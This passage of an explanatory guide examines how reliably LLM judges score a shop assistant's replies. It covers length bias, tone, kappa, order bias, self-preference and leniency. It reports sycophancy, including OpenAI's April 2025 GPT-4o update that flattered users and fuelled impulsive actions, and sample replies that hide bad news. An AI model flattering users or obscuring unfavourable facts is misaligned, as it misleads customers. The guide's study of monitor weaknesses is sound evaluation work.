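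That caution is well founded, because Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested five of the same judges and got a different result. Soumik used 50 pairs in which one answer was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. The last column is the share of pairs in which the judge preferred the longer answer minus the share in which it preferred the shorter one:

| Judge | Norman and colleagues, correlation with length | Soumik, net preference for the longer answer |
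|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 |

With 50 pairs, the last two values are too close to zero to mean much, but the first two are large. Soumik treats a tie as the right verdict. If the extra text is only filler, the shorter answer should win, which would make the first three judges look even worse. On another 25 pairs, in which one answer was cut short, all five judges chose the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time.

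Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, also found that judges clearly preferred longer summaries. Their four judges compared summaries of 200 newspaper articles, and the longer summary won 74% of the decided pairs, although it was only 13 to 14 words longer on average. The correlation between length and verdict was about 0.25. After the researchers held all summaries to the same length budget, the longer one still won 57%. Two of the four judges, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120b, were also among Norman and colleagues' 21, so newer models can't fully explain the near-zero result.

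Length probably matters more when two summaries are almost equally good, because a few extra words can then decide the verdict, while larger differences in quality can outweigh it. Norman and colleagues' correlations are still surprisingly low, even for unbiased judges, because longer answers often contain more of what the user asked for. How they calculated the correlations may explain part of the contrast.

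### Length in single-output scoring

These pairwise results don't show how length affects a judge's score when it rates one reply on its own, as the shop's monitor does. With a single reply, the judge has no shorter answer to compare it with, which in a pair can reveal that the extra text adds nothing.

Medical benchmarks that grade each answer against a list of criteria have found enough of a length effect to correct for it. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) uses a correction introduced for one of them, HealthBench Professional. With *s* as the score from 0 to 1 and *ℓ* as the length in characters, the adjusted score is

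$$s_{\text{len}} = s - 0.0000294\,(\ell - 2000)$$

The correction lowers the score of a 4,000-character answer by about 0.06. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) uses a similar correction and reports that scores rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters.

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and judge one another's answers. An answer twice as long ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, after adjustment for the question, the judge, the model that wrote it and its position in the list. Its rubric score was also higher. But each judge saw all eight answers together, and completeness was one of the five criteria, so longer answers may have done better partly because they were more complete.

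The wording of a rubric can produce the same effect. According to *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had essentially no relation to whether answers met criteria that require something to be absent. A rubric made up only of items like "mentions the deadline" doesn't penalize an answer for being too long.

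The most direct evidence of bias toward long answers comes from *The Unreliable Judges*, which compares six models with 71 human experts. When the researchers paired answers with the wrong questions, only the long ones kept their high scores. The experts' scores did not correlate with length.

Not every judge model gives longer answers higher scores. *Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports a correlation of at most 0.15 between length and score. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of the specially trained models, but the extra length did not raise their scores.

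Because results vary so much by judge and rubric, the shop should test its own judge and rubric. It could take 50 replies that people consider good and make two copies of each, one padded with repetition and one with the deadline removed. The judge then scores all 150 separately, in random order. If the padded copies score higher than the originals, the judge is rewarding length. If the copies without a deadline score as well as the originals, the judge is not detecting the omission, and an effort to shorten replies could remove deadlines without lowering the score.

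## Positivity: sentiment, courtesy and flattery

A reply can be correct, short and complete and still sound rude, so a team may also want to score positivity. The word can mean at least four things:

- Sentiment is the emotional tone of the words, from very negative to very positive.
- Courtesy is whether the reply treats the customer with respect.
- Optimism is how good the reply makes the facts look.
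- Agreement is whether the reply sides with what the customer believes or plans to do.

Suppose the customer with the opened headphones asks for a refund and the assistant answers, "I'm sorry, we can't refund opened headphones. You can have store credit instead." It could instead answer, "Great news! Send the headphones back and we'll credit you!" The customer with the unopened pair writes that she will try them over the weekend and return them for a refund if she dislikes them. The assistant replies, "What a sensible plan! Enjoy your weekend!" but doesn't tell her that she can get only store credit once she opens the box.

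| Reply | Sentiment | Courtesy | Optimism | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal | Neutral or slightly negative | High | Fits the facts | Low |
| Cheerful answer that hides bad news | Very positive | High | Too high | Seems high |
| Praise for a poor plan | Very positive | High | Too high | Complete |

The polite refusal is the best of these replies, but it gets the lowest sentiment score. A courtesy judge would pass all of them. A factual-consistency judge might also pass them all, because the returns page does offer a credit and the praise contains no explicit claim about the policy. A judge can catch the two bad replies only if it is given the returns page and asked what the customer will believe after reading them.

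### A target range instead of a maximum

The right amount of optimism depends on the facts, and the right amount of agreement depends on whether the customer is right, so more of either is not always better. The acceptable range for sentiment varies with the message. On a scale from 1 (very negative) to 7 (very positive), the shop might accept 4 to 6 for ordinary replies and 3 to 5 for refusals.

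The shop should report the share of replies below the range and the share above it, because an average can't show whether replies stay within the range. If half the ordinary replies score 3 and half score 7, the average is 5, the same as if every reply scored 5.

Aiming for the highest positivity score can also make replies less accurate. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models to write more warmly and then asked them factual and medical questions. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often than the originals, and 11.9 points more often when the user mentioned being sad. They were also about 40% more likely to affirm a user's mistaken belief.

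Three of the models also went through the same training with cold, direct replies, and their accuracy stayed about the same or improved, so it is unlikely that the training process itself caused the errors. All but the smallest of the warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a team could easily miss the drop in accuracy. The shop is more likely to edit a prompt than to train a model, but Ibrahim and colleagues report that asking for warmth in the prompt may cause a similar drop.

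Customers may not want the extra praise. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), about 1,500 people discussed decisions, such as how to invest money, with a chatbot. In some conversations, the chatbot had instructions to make people feel confident in the choice they already leaned towards. People rated this version 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable than the ordinary one. These differences are tiny, but they give a company no reason to add flattery.

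Plain sentiment is still worth tracking, as long as nobody tries to maximise the score. A judge can score it without a source, so it is practical to check many replies, and the results are easy to compare from week to week. A sudden drop after a prompt edit may mean that replies have become curt, and a sudden rise may mean that they now obscure bad news.

### How accurately judges rate sentiment

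*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (Vaugrante and Hagendorff, 2026) compared judge models' ratings of sentiment with people's. Grok 4.1 wrote sentences of varying sentiment, and ten people rated each of 501 sentences from 1 to 7. Ten recent models then rated the same sentences using three prompts and four scales, giving 120 combinations of model, prompt and scale. The shortest prompt gave little more than the scale and the output format, while the longest explained every point on the scale and included many examples. A parallel experiment covered toxicity, meaning rude, offensive or discriminatory language.

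If *j*ᵢ is the judge's rating of sentence *i*, converted to the 1–7 scale, and *h*ᵢ is the average of the human ratings, then over *N* sentences

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(j_i-h_i) \qquad \text{error per item} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|j_i-h_i|$$

A judge that rates one sentence a point too high and another a point too low has a bias of 0 but an error of 1 per item. The study's abstract gives a deviation of 0.11 points, which is the average size of the bias over both experiments. The error on a single sentence was several times larger:

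| | Sentiment | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 501 | 521 |
| People who rated each sentence | 10 | 15 |
| Agreement between people (1 is perfect, 0 is chance) | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Average size of the bias | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Error per item, all prompts | 0.37 | 0.61 |
| Error per item, shortest prompt | 0.39 | 0.68 |
| Error per item, longest prompt | 0.36 | 0.50 |

A more detailed prompt made little difference for sentiment, probably because the models can already recognize a positive sentence. It did help for toxicity, where people agree with each other less, which suggests that toxicity is more a matter of opinion.

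Part of the sentiment error may come from rounding. A judge that answers in whole numbers can't match a human average of 5.4. If the human averages are spread evenly between whole numbers, rounding alone produces an average error of 0.25 points. This would help explain why the error was 0.41 on the 1–7 scale but 0.33 when judges answered from 0 to 100. The scale also affected toxicity ratings. When it ran from −3 to 3, judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average, perhaps because they treated zero as "neutral" rather than moderately toxic.

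No model was consistently best. Averaging three different models' ratings reduced the sentiment bias by 37%.

Older software did much worse on individual sentences. VADER, which scores sentiment with a word list and some rules, had an error of 1.18 points per item. But its errors mostly cancelled out, leaving a bias of only 0.05, about the same as the judges'. A shop that wants only a monthly average could therefore try a free tool like VADER first, after checking it on the shop's own replies, where the errors may not cancel out.

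The experiment used single sentences that a model had written to cover a wide range of sentiment. A support reply may apologise, refuse and offer help within three sentences, and a judge has to decide how to weigh them. Support replies probably also differ less in tone. If nearly all of them fall between 4 and 6, an error of 0.37 is large compared with the differences between them. The study therefore supports using judges to track average sentiment more than it supports flagging individual replies. (It also tested judges on whether answers were correct, where prompt detail mainly changed how strict they were.)

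### Defining tone in a rubric

A rubric can describe a target range in words. Airbnb's readability rubric, printed by Girme and colleagues, sets the target as the voice of a friendly travel agent, "warm but professional". A text fails if it is too formal, too casual ("awesome vibes"), too salesy ("amazing!") or robotic, so excessive cheerfulness is a fault, as is coldness. "Host mentions a pool and hot tub available near downtown" passes, although its sentiment is close to neutral. "The listing mentions a pool!" fails because of the exclamation mark and because "listing" is an internal term.

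The rubric combines tone, grammar and formatting in a single score, but the judge's explanation includes the type of each error, so the team can count tone problems separately. Girme and colleagues warn that a judge can't apply a rubric consistently if people can't, citing "readable and up to our standards" as wording that is too vague. The question "Is the reply positive?" is also too vague to apply consistently.

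The shop could write its own tone rubric like this:

```text
Score 1 if the reply sounds like a polite, calm shop assistant.
Score 0 if it has any of these problems, and name each one:

- cold: gives bad news with no apology or next step
- rude: blames, mocks or lectures the customer
- gushing: praises the customer or repeats thanks
- mismatched: sounds cheerful about bad news

Do not lower the score because the answer is no.

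"We can't refund opened headphones, sorry. You can have
store credit instead." -> 1
"Great news! You get store credit instead of a refund!" -> 0 (mismatched)
```

The line about refusals matters because a judge might otherwise treat an unwelcome answer as unfriendly. This rubric covers courtesy and sentiment, so the shop should use a separate judge that has the returns page to check for replies that agree with a poor plan.

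### When tone affects other scores

The emotional tone of a reply can also change a judge's verdict on its other qualities. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) had six judge models pick the better of two answers to mathematics and science questions, then had a model rewrite an answer in an emotional tone while keeping its content. The judges made the same choice as before in only 65% to 80% of cases, compared with at least 97% when they judged the unchanged answers again.

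The judge models generally rated emotional answers lower. They became less accurate when the better answer was emotional and more accurate when the worse one was. Cheerfulness had the smallest effect and fear the largest. A judge could therefore penalise a correct reply for its tone, even if the tone is friendly.

Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, gave the worse answer an emotional tone and removed that tone from the better one. They then measured the share of each judge's originally correct choices that became wrong, which ranged from 3.0% for Kimi K2 to 51.4% for Prometheus, a small model trained specifically for judging. When the worse answer instead flattered or agreed with the user, the share was 8.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 50.3% for Auto-J, another specialised judge. General-purpose models were usually less affected by these changes than models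 trained as judges.

Some of these reversals may be chance, because the measure ignores choices that went from wrong to right. Over all 12 kinds of change in the benchmark, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from right to wrong 384 times and from wrong to right 291 times, a net loss of 93 correct choices out of 4,504. Both studies also used pairs of answers and models that are now old, so the shop can't learn from them how much tone affects its own judge. As with length, the shop could test this on copies of its own replies rewritten in a cheerful tone, with every fact unchanged.

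### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users to please them, and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. Researchers call such excessive flattery and agreement sycophancy. OpenAI completed the release on 25 April, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

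The update generally did well on OpenAI's prepared tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release tests measured sycophancy, and nobody had explicitly asked the hands-on testers to look for it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users.

Users' approval probably also helped cause the problem. The update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, so training favoured the kinds of replies users had liked. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback and describes the replies as "overly supportive but disingenuous". The explanation is plausible, but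 it comes from OpenAI, and neither post gives figures for the test results or for how often the model flattered users.

The shop could make the same mistake with a feedback button. A customer who is promised a full refund is likely to click thumbs-up before she knows whether the promise holds, while one who gets a polite and correct refusal may click thumbs-down. The shop would learn more by comparing the ratings with later complaints about the same replies.

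Participants in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment did not prefer extra flattery, whereas OpenAI's test users apparently liked the update. The settings were very different, since the experiment used conversations of about three minutes on assigned decisions and OpenAI's update changed more than the amount of flattery. The two cases suggest that a team can't assume more flattery will move user ratings in a particular direction.

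OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behaviour problems block a release, even if user tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early, announce even subtle changes, and give more weight to hands-on testing and, when using feedback, to long-term satisfaction. When a company builds on someone else's model, the tone of the replies can change without any edit to the prompt. Having the model version in the log would help the company find the cause.

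### Scoring flattery

A judge of flattery needs criteria that depend on what the user said. *Sweet Talkers* (2026), a study of relationship advice, uses a judge prompt that scores a response 1 or 0 based only on whether it is "emotionally validating". This measures one part of sycophancy, but "I'm sorry, that must be frustrating" would also get a 1, and that is the kind of sentence the shop wants its assistant to write.

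Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) uses criteria that better separate flattery from kindness. The judge checks whether the model is willing to push back, keeps its position when challenged, speaks frankly and gives praise in proportion to the merit of the idea. The judge found sycophancy in 9% of about 38,000 conversations in which people asked Claude, the company's assistant, for personal guidance. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. It was 18% when the user pushed back and 9% when the user did not.

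An overall rate can therefore hide a topic where flattery is common, and a test set of single questions can miss replies that change under pressure. The judge was a Claude model, and Anthropic had people check only a small subset of its verdicts, so the differences between topics are probably more reliable than the exact rates.

Flattery and enthusiasm also need separate scores. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026), in *The Social Sycophancy Scale*, developed an eight-item questionnaire using ratings from 877 people who read conversations with chatbots. The items fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. In the two later studies, trust in the chatbot correlated negatively with perceived obsequiousness (−0.26 and −0.34) and positively with perceived excitement (0.24 and 0.25). A single positivity score would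 combine the two qualities even though readers seem to react to them in opposite ways.

The researchers then had three judge models apply the questionnaire to 838 conversations. Some of the chatbots had instructions to flatter the user and others to challenge the user's view. These are the average ratings from 1 to 5, with the people's ratings from the last human study:

| Quality | People, flattering chatbot | People, challenging chatbot | Judges, flattering chatbot | Judges, challenging chatbot |
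|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncritical agreement | 4.20 | 3.01 | 4.81–4.87 | 2.26–2.61 |
| Obsequiousness | 3.64 | 2.37 | 4.72–4.98 | 2.27–2.89 |
| Excitement | 4.01 | 3.61 | 4.53–4.92 | 2.32–2.98 |

People rated the two chatbots only 0.4 points apart on excitement, while the judge models rated them about 2 points apart. Perhaps the judge models detected the flattery and raised their other ratings too. The people also rated far fewer conversations, which may partly explain the discrepancy. Rehani and colleagues' results show that judge models can tell two extreme chatbots apart. This is weaker than their conclusion that judge models can do what human raters do, because the models may not rate an ordinary conversation as a person would.

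Agreement may be easier to measure by content than by tone. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 arguments for and against the choices in their experiment and had a judge mark which ones the chatbot mentioned. On average, 62% of the ordinary chatbot's arguments supported the user's leaning, compared with 77% for the version instructed to encourage the user. The judge also rated agreement and flattery from 1 to 9. Of these three measures, the share of supporting arguments predicted people's final decisions best, and flattery predicted them worst.

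All 102 other models tested with the same method favoured the user's side, with no clear trend since 2024. Models added after April 2026 needed a newer judge because the provider had retired the old one. A difference between the two judges could hide a small trend.

The shop can use this method without a long list of arguments. According to the returns page, opening the box rules out a refund, and that alone is a decisive argument against the plan to try the headphones over the weekend. A judge model that has the page can check whether the reply mentions this, however friendly the reply sounds.

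## Reliability of judge models: repeatability, agreement with people and bias

The shop now has judges for factual consistency, conciseness, tone and flattery. How far it can trust them depends on three properties:

- Repeatability means that the judge returns the same verdict when it gets the same input again.
- Agreement means that its verdicts match people's verdicts.
- Validity means that it measures the quality it is supposed to measure.

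A repeatable judge doesn't necessarily agree with people. A judge that passes every reply is perfectly repeatable, but it disagrees with people about every bad reply. A judge can also agree with people and still lack validity. If the people who mark the shop's replies don't look up the returns page, they will probably pass the friendly promise of a refund for opened headphones. A judge that passes it too will agree with them, although the promise is wrong.

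### Cohen's kappa

If people mark 90 of 100 replies as good, a judge that passes everything agrees with them 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of replies on which the judge and the people agree. *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if the judge handed out the same mix of verdicts at random. People pass 90% of the replies and the judge passes 100%, so

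$$p_e = 0.9 \times 1.0 + 0.1 \times 0 = 0.9 \qquad \kappa = \frac{0.9 - 0.9}{1 - 0.9} = 0$$

The judge in Husain and Shankar's example caught 8 of 10 bad outputs and passed 95 of 100 good ones. It agreed with people on 94% of the outputs, compared with 91% for a judge that passes everything. The difference is much clearer in kappa, which is 0.66 for the first judge and 0 for the second.

Kappa also depends on how common bad outputs are. If the same 10 bad outputs are among 1,000 good ones, and the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same, its agreement with people rises to 95% but its kappa falls to 0.22. Kappa from a test set with many bad outputs does not reliably predict kappa on live traffic, where failures are rarer.

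### 21 judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues, whose 21 judges showed almost no verbosity bias, also compared agreement with kappa. Their roughly 541,000 judgments come from three sets of answer pairs. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, JudgeBench has one objectively correct answer in each pair, and RewardBench has one chosen and one rejected answer. The judges ran at temperature 0 with their reasoning switched off or limited where possible. These are six of them:

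| Judge | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench kappa | JudgeBench kappa | RewardBench kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 0.511 | 0.841 | 0.898 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 0.875 | 0.879 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 0.465 | 0.283 | 0.769 |
| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 0.606 | 0.879 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 82.8% | 0.430 | 0.715 | 0.834 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 81.0% | 0.406 | 0.289 | 0.616 |

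On MT-Bench, kappa was 34 to 41 points lower than agreement for every judge. Norman and colleagues attribute this gap to chance agreement, but chance can explain only part of it. MT-Bench allows three verdicts: the first answer is better, the second is better, or they tie. The agreement figure leaves out every pair that people called a tie, while kappa appears to include them. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, so 85% agreement should give

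$$\kappa = \frac{0.85 - 0.33}{1 - 0.33} \approx 0.78$$

The paper instead gives a kappa of about 0.48, which at that chance level corresponds to agreement on only about 65% of the pairs. Most of the gap therefore probably comes from the ties. On RewardBench, which has no ties, the average gap was only about 10 points. Kappa is still worth reporting, but a team should calculate it on the same outputs as the agreement figure beside it.

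The ranking of the judges also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B was 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, while Minimax M2.7 rose from 17th to 5th. Ranks on MT-Bench mean little, because neighbouring judges differed in kappa by less than 0.01 on average. But Llama and Claude Opus 4.6 scored almost the same on MT-Bench and very differently on JudgeBench. Agreeing with people's preferences is evidently a different skill from recognising a correct answer, and the second matters more for the shop's factual-consistency judge.

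Norman and colleagues found two judges that were highly repeatable but strongly biased towards one of the two positions in a pair. They measured repeatability with Krippendorff's alpha, which is related to kappa but can compare more than two sets of verdicts. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992, the highest of any judge they tested for repeatability, but it favoured one position in 69% of its verdicts. It saw every pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and favoured one position in 62.5% of its verdicts. A repeat test can't reveal this kind of bias, because it affects every run in the same way.

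### Same input, different verdict

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, compare 29 pairs of answers 50 times each at temperature 1. For each pair, the flip rate is the share of trials that differed from the judge's most common verdict:

$$\text{flip rate} = 1 - \frac{\max(n_A,\, n_B,\, n_{\text{tie}})}{N}$$

The flip rate averaged 13.6% but varied widely across pairs. Each judge gave the same verdict in all 50 trials on about a third of the pairs, and had a flip rate above 20% on 8 of the 29 pairs. The highest rate was 56%, which can exceed 50% because judges could also call a tie. These figures probably overstate the noise in ordinary use, because Yagubyan chose pairs that were close in quality and randomized the order of the answers on every trial, so the flips include the effect of order.

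At temperature 0, the average flip rate fell to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini and 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. Yagubyan attributes the remaining flips to the provider's systems, where rounding and request batching can change a result slightly.

The two judges also scored each answer on its own from 1 to 10, again 50 times. A single score had a 95% margin of about 1.2 points either way, so the difference between an 8 and a 9 for one reply means very little. Averaging over 400 replies shrinks the margin to 0.06 points.

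*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark of language models for German public administration, supports this. GPT-4o Mini scored the faithfulness of 200 answers ten times each at temperature 0, using the claim-by-claim method. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores for the same answer had a standard deviation of 0.043, but the 95% interval for the average was only 0.014 wide. The shop can therefore track a weekly average using one verdict per reply, but it might run the judge again before acting on a single borderline reply.

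In Yagubyan's data, a single vote had an 86.6% chance of matching the judge's own majority over 50 trials, and it took 11 votes to reach 95%. On the harder pairs, even 50 votes weren't enough. These figures measure agreement with the judge's usual verdict, right or wrong, so voting makes a judge more repeatable but can't correct a mistake it makes most of the time.

### Answer order

Order bias arises only when a judge compares answers, so it doesn't affect a monitor that scores one reply at a time. Such a monitor's scores can still be affected by self-preference, leniency, the rating scale, vague criteria, the reply's length and tone, and a missing source.

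When two answers are almost equally good, their order can determine which one the judge picks. Another paper called *Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) examined 15 judges over more than 150,000 evaluations and found that order bias depended strongly on the difference in quality between the answers and only weakly on length. Harder questions seem to increase the bias. In Norman and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed the median judge's verdict in 9% of pairs on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench.

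Stronger judges are less affected by the order of the answers, but it still changes some of their verdicts. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) swapped the two answers in each pair of LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately tricky pairs. The small model Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0% of its verdicts, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%.

If the shop compares an old and a new prompt and always puts the new prompt's reply in the position its judge favours, the new prompt can appear better even when the replies are equally good. With a bias like Qwen 3 8B's, it would win about 69% of these comparisons. The usual remedy is to judge every pair in both orders, which doubles the cost of judging, and to count conflicting verdicts as a tie.

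Pairwise verdicts can also contradict each other, as when a judge prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked for such loops in comparisons of eight summaries for each of 30 documents. When four judges compared the summaries for coherence, loops made up only 0.8% to 4.1% of all possible triples, but 33% to 50% of the documents had at least one. Scores given to one summary at a time can't form loops.

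### Preference for a model's own text

A judge that often picks its own answers may be right to do so, since a strong judge also tends to write good answers. A fair test therefore needs a baseline. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) measures how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer and how often it prefers an equally poor answer from a model of similar ability, and counts only the difference as self-preference. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) also compares answers of equal quality, and allows for bias in either direction, since some judges may mark their own text down.

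In Ansari and colleagues' study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the other judges ranked it. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this bias, and judges without a rubric were just as biased as judges with one.

That study had judges rank several answers together. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is closer to the shop's situation, because its judges check outputs against a rubric. It expresses the bias as a ratio, where values above 1 indicate self-preference. One theory is that judges favour predictable text, and their own text is the most predictable to them. But when the paper compared only highly predictable outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming tasks, though only 1.03 on medical questions. For programs that the judge recognised as its own, the ratio was 1.88.

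Other researchers found no such preference. *MÖVE* had three judge models score their own outputs, each other's and those of other models, and found no significant self-preference after allowing for quality. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select items instead of writing text, so that style couldn't influence the judges. Self-preference disappeared when the source was hidden. But judges raised their scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered them for selections labelled as another's, regardless of who had made them.

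These results are compatible if a judge's bias depends more on how closely an answer matches its own output in style and content than on whether the answer carries its name. A model that misreads the returns page when it answers a customer may misread it in the same way when it judges the answer. Hiding names wouldn't prevent this. Using a judge from a different company might, although *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes research in which judges also favoured other models that behave like them. The shop should use its own labelled replies to test whether the judge misses the mistakes its assistant makes.

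### Leniency

Two judges can make the same number of mistakes but in opposite directions. Vaugrante and Hagendorff also had the ten models from their sentiment experiment classify 600 answers to very difficult questions as correct or incorrect. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the answers, and the judges also received the correct answer to each question. Combining the ten models with three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort gave 60 versions of the judge.

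The judges' average accuracy was 96.5%, and no version fell below 92.7%. Leniency in this study is the share of a judge's mistakes in which it passed a wrong answer. It was 81.3% with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest. Nine of the ten models became stricter with the longer prompt, while accuracy barely changed. Reasoning effort made no clear difference to accuracy or leniency.

At 96.5% accuracy, a judge makes 21 mistakes on 600 answers. With the shortest prompt, it would pass about 17 wrong answers and flag about 4 right ones, so the measured failure rate would be about 2.2 percentage points too low. With the longest prompt, it would pass about 11 wrong answers and flag about 10 right ones, so the errors would almost cancel out. If the shop rewrites its judge's prompt, its dashboard could show more failures the next day even though the replies are no worse.

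The accuracy figure should be treated with caution because most of the correct labels came from the judges themselves. If at least 90% of the 60 judge versions agreed on an answer, their verdict became the label. This happened for 553 of the 600 answers, and people labelled the other 47. The versions were unanimous on 429 of the 553, so all of them were automatically scored as correct on those answers. If nearly all the judges had made the same mistake, the study would have counted it as correct.

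The published figures imply that the judges' average error rate on the 47 answers that people labelled was at least 18%. An average version made 21 mistakes. At most about 12 of these could have been on the 124 answers where agreement was high but not complete, because no more than 10% of the verdicts there were in the minority. That leaves at least about 9 for the 47 labelled answers. These were the most disputed answers, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary ones, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on easy cases.

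Changes in leniency are better established than the overall accuracy because the versions can be compared on the same answers. The choice of model had an even larger effect than the prompt. On the 124 answers with high but incomplete agreement, Gemini 3.7 Flash's only mistakes were passing wrong answers, while GPT-5.5's were rejecting correct ones. Gemini 3.7 Flash was judging another Google model's answers, so self-preference may have contributed. A team should therefore measure sensitivity and specificity again for each new version of its judge.

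### Scales, labels and layout

The numbers on a rating scale can influence a judge apart from what the rubric says they mean. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, tested this by turning scales around, so that 1 meant "excellent" and 5 meant "poor". They then converted the reversed score *s*ʳ back to the normal direction:

$$\tilde{s} = s_{\min} + s_{\max} - s^{r}$$

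On a five-point scale, a reversed score of 1 becomes 6 − 1 = 5. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result in both directions, apart from the noise of any repeat run. Kim and colleagues therefore also ran the normal scale twice. These are the shares of identical scores for three judges on SummEval, the collection of summaries that Gupta and Kumar also used:

| Judge | Normal scale, two runs | Normal and reversed scale |
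|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 97.7% | 80.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 90.1% | 65.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.2% | 81.9% |

Gemma was the most repeatable of the three, but reversing the scale reduced its agreement far more than GPT-5.4's. Across seven judges and five benchmarks, reversal reduced agreement by more than the variation between repeated runs in 34 of 35 cases, and by more than Kim and colleagues' threshold of two percentage points in 30 of them.

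High numbers usually mean good quality in the text that models learn from, so a reversed scale is an unusually awkward instruction. The test shows that judges rely partly on the numbers, but not that scores on a normal scale are wrong by the same amount. Kim and colleagues suggest averaging the scores from both directions, which takes one extra run. It is simpler for a monitor to keep high scores for good replies or to use the words "pass" and "fail".

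Smaller changes to the rubric also affect scores. In *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Dou and colleagues (2025) listed the five score levels in a different order or replaced the numbers with letters or Roman numerals. GPT-4o changed between 16% and 28% of its scores, and smaller models often changed more. GPT-4o's average shift was at most about a third of a point. Kim and colleagues' repeat runs show that some of these scores would have changed on a rerun anyway, so the effect of the rubric changes alone is smaller.

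In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's rating experiments, finer scales gave smaller errors, and the best judge depended on the scale. Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked among the top three judges on the seven-point sentiment scale but eighth to tenth on the 0-to-100 scale.

Yes-or-no verdicts may be more stable than scores. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) altered texts in ways that shouldn't affect the verdict and checked whether four judge models still returned the expected one. The judges did better when they answered yes or no about harmful content than when they graded essays from 1 to 6. Part of this gap comes from the measure, which counts a one-point shift on an essay as a failure. The essay scores were usually close to the expected ones, with an average error below half a point.

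On most of the benchmarks, adding blank lines, spaces or indentation disrupted the judges' assessments more than rewording the text did. Each test used only about ten samples, so this result is tentative. The shop can easily guard against this effect by having code remove extra blank space before a reply goes to the judge.

### Vague criteria

Judge models score answers differently where a rubric leaves a question open. *MÖVE* compared faithfulness scores from GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral-Large-3 on the same 200 answers. GPT-4o Mini gave the lowest score on 90% of them. It marked a causal claim as unsupported unless the source stated the link outright, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. Agreement between the judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.51, below the conventional minimum of 0.67.

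Differences between the judges were two to four times as large as differences between repeated runs of one judge, depending on the measure. Running GPT-4o Mini ten times would therefore have given a false sense of certainty. The judges also disagreed about which answers were better, so adding a fixed amount to the strict judge's scores wouldn't have made them agree.

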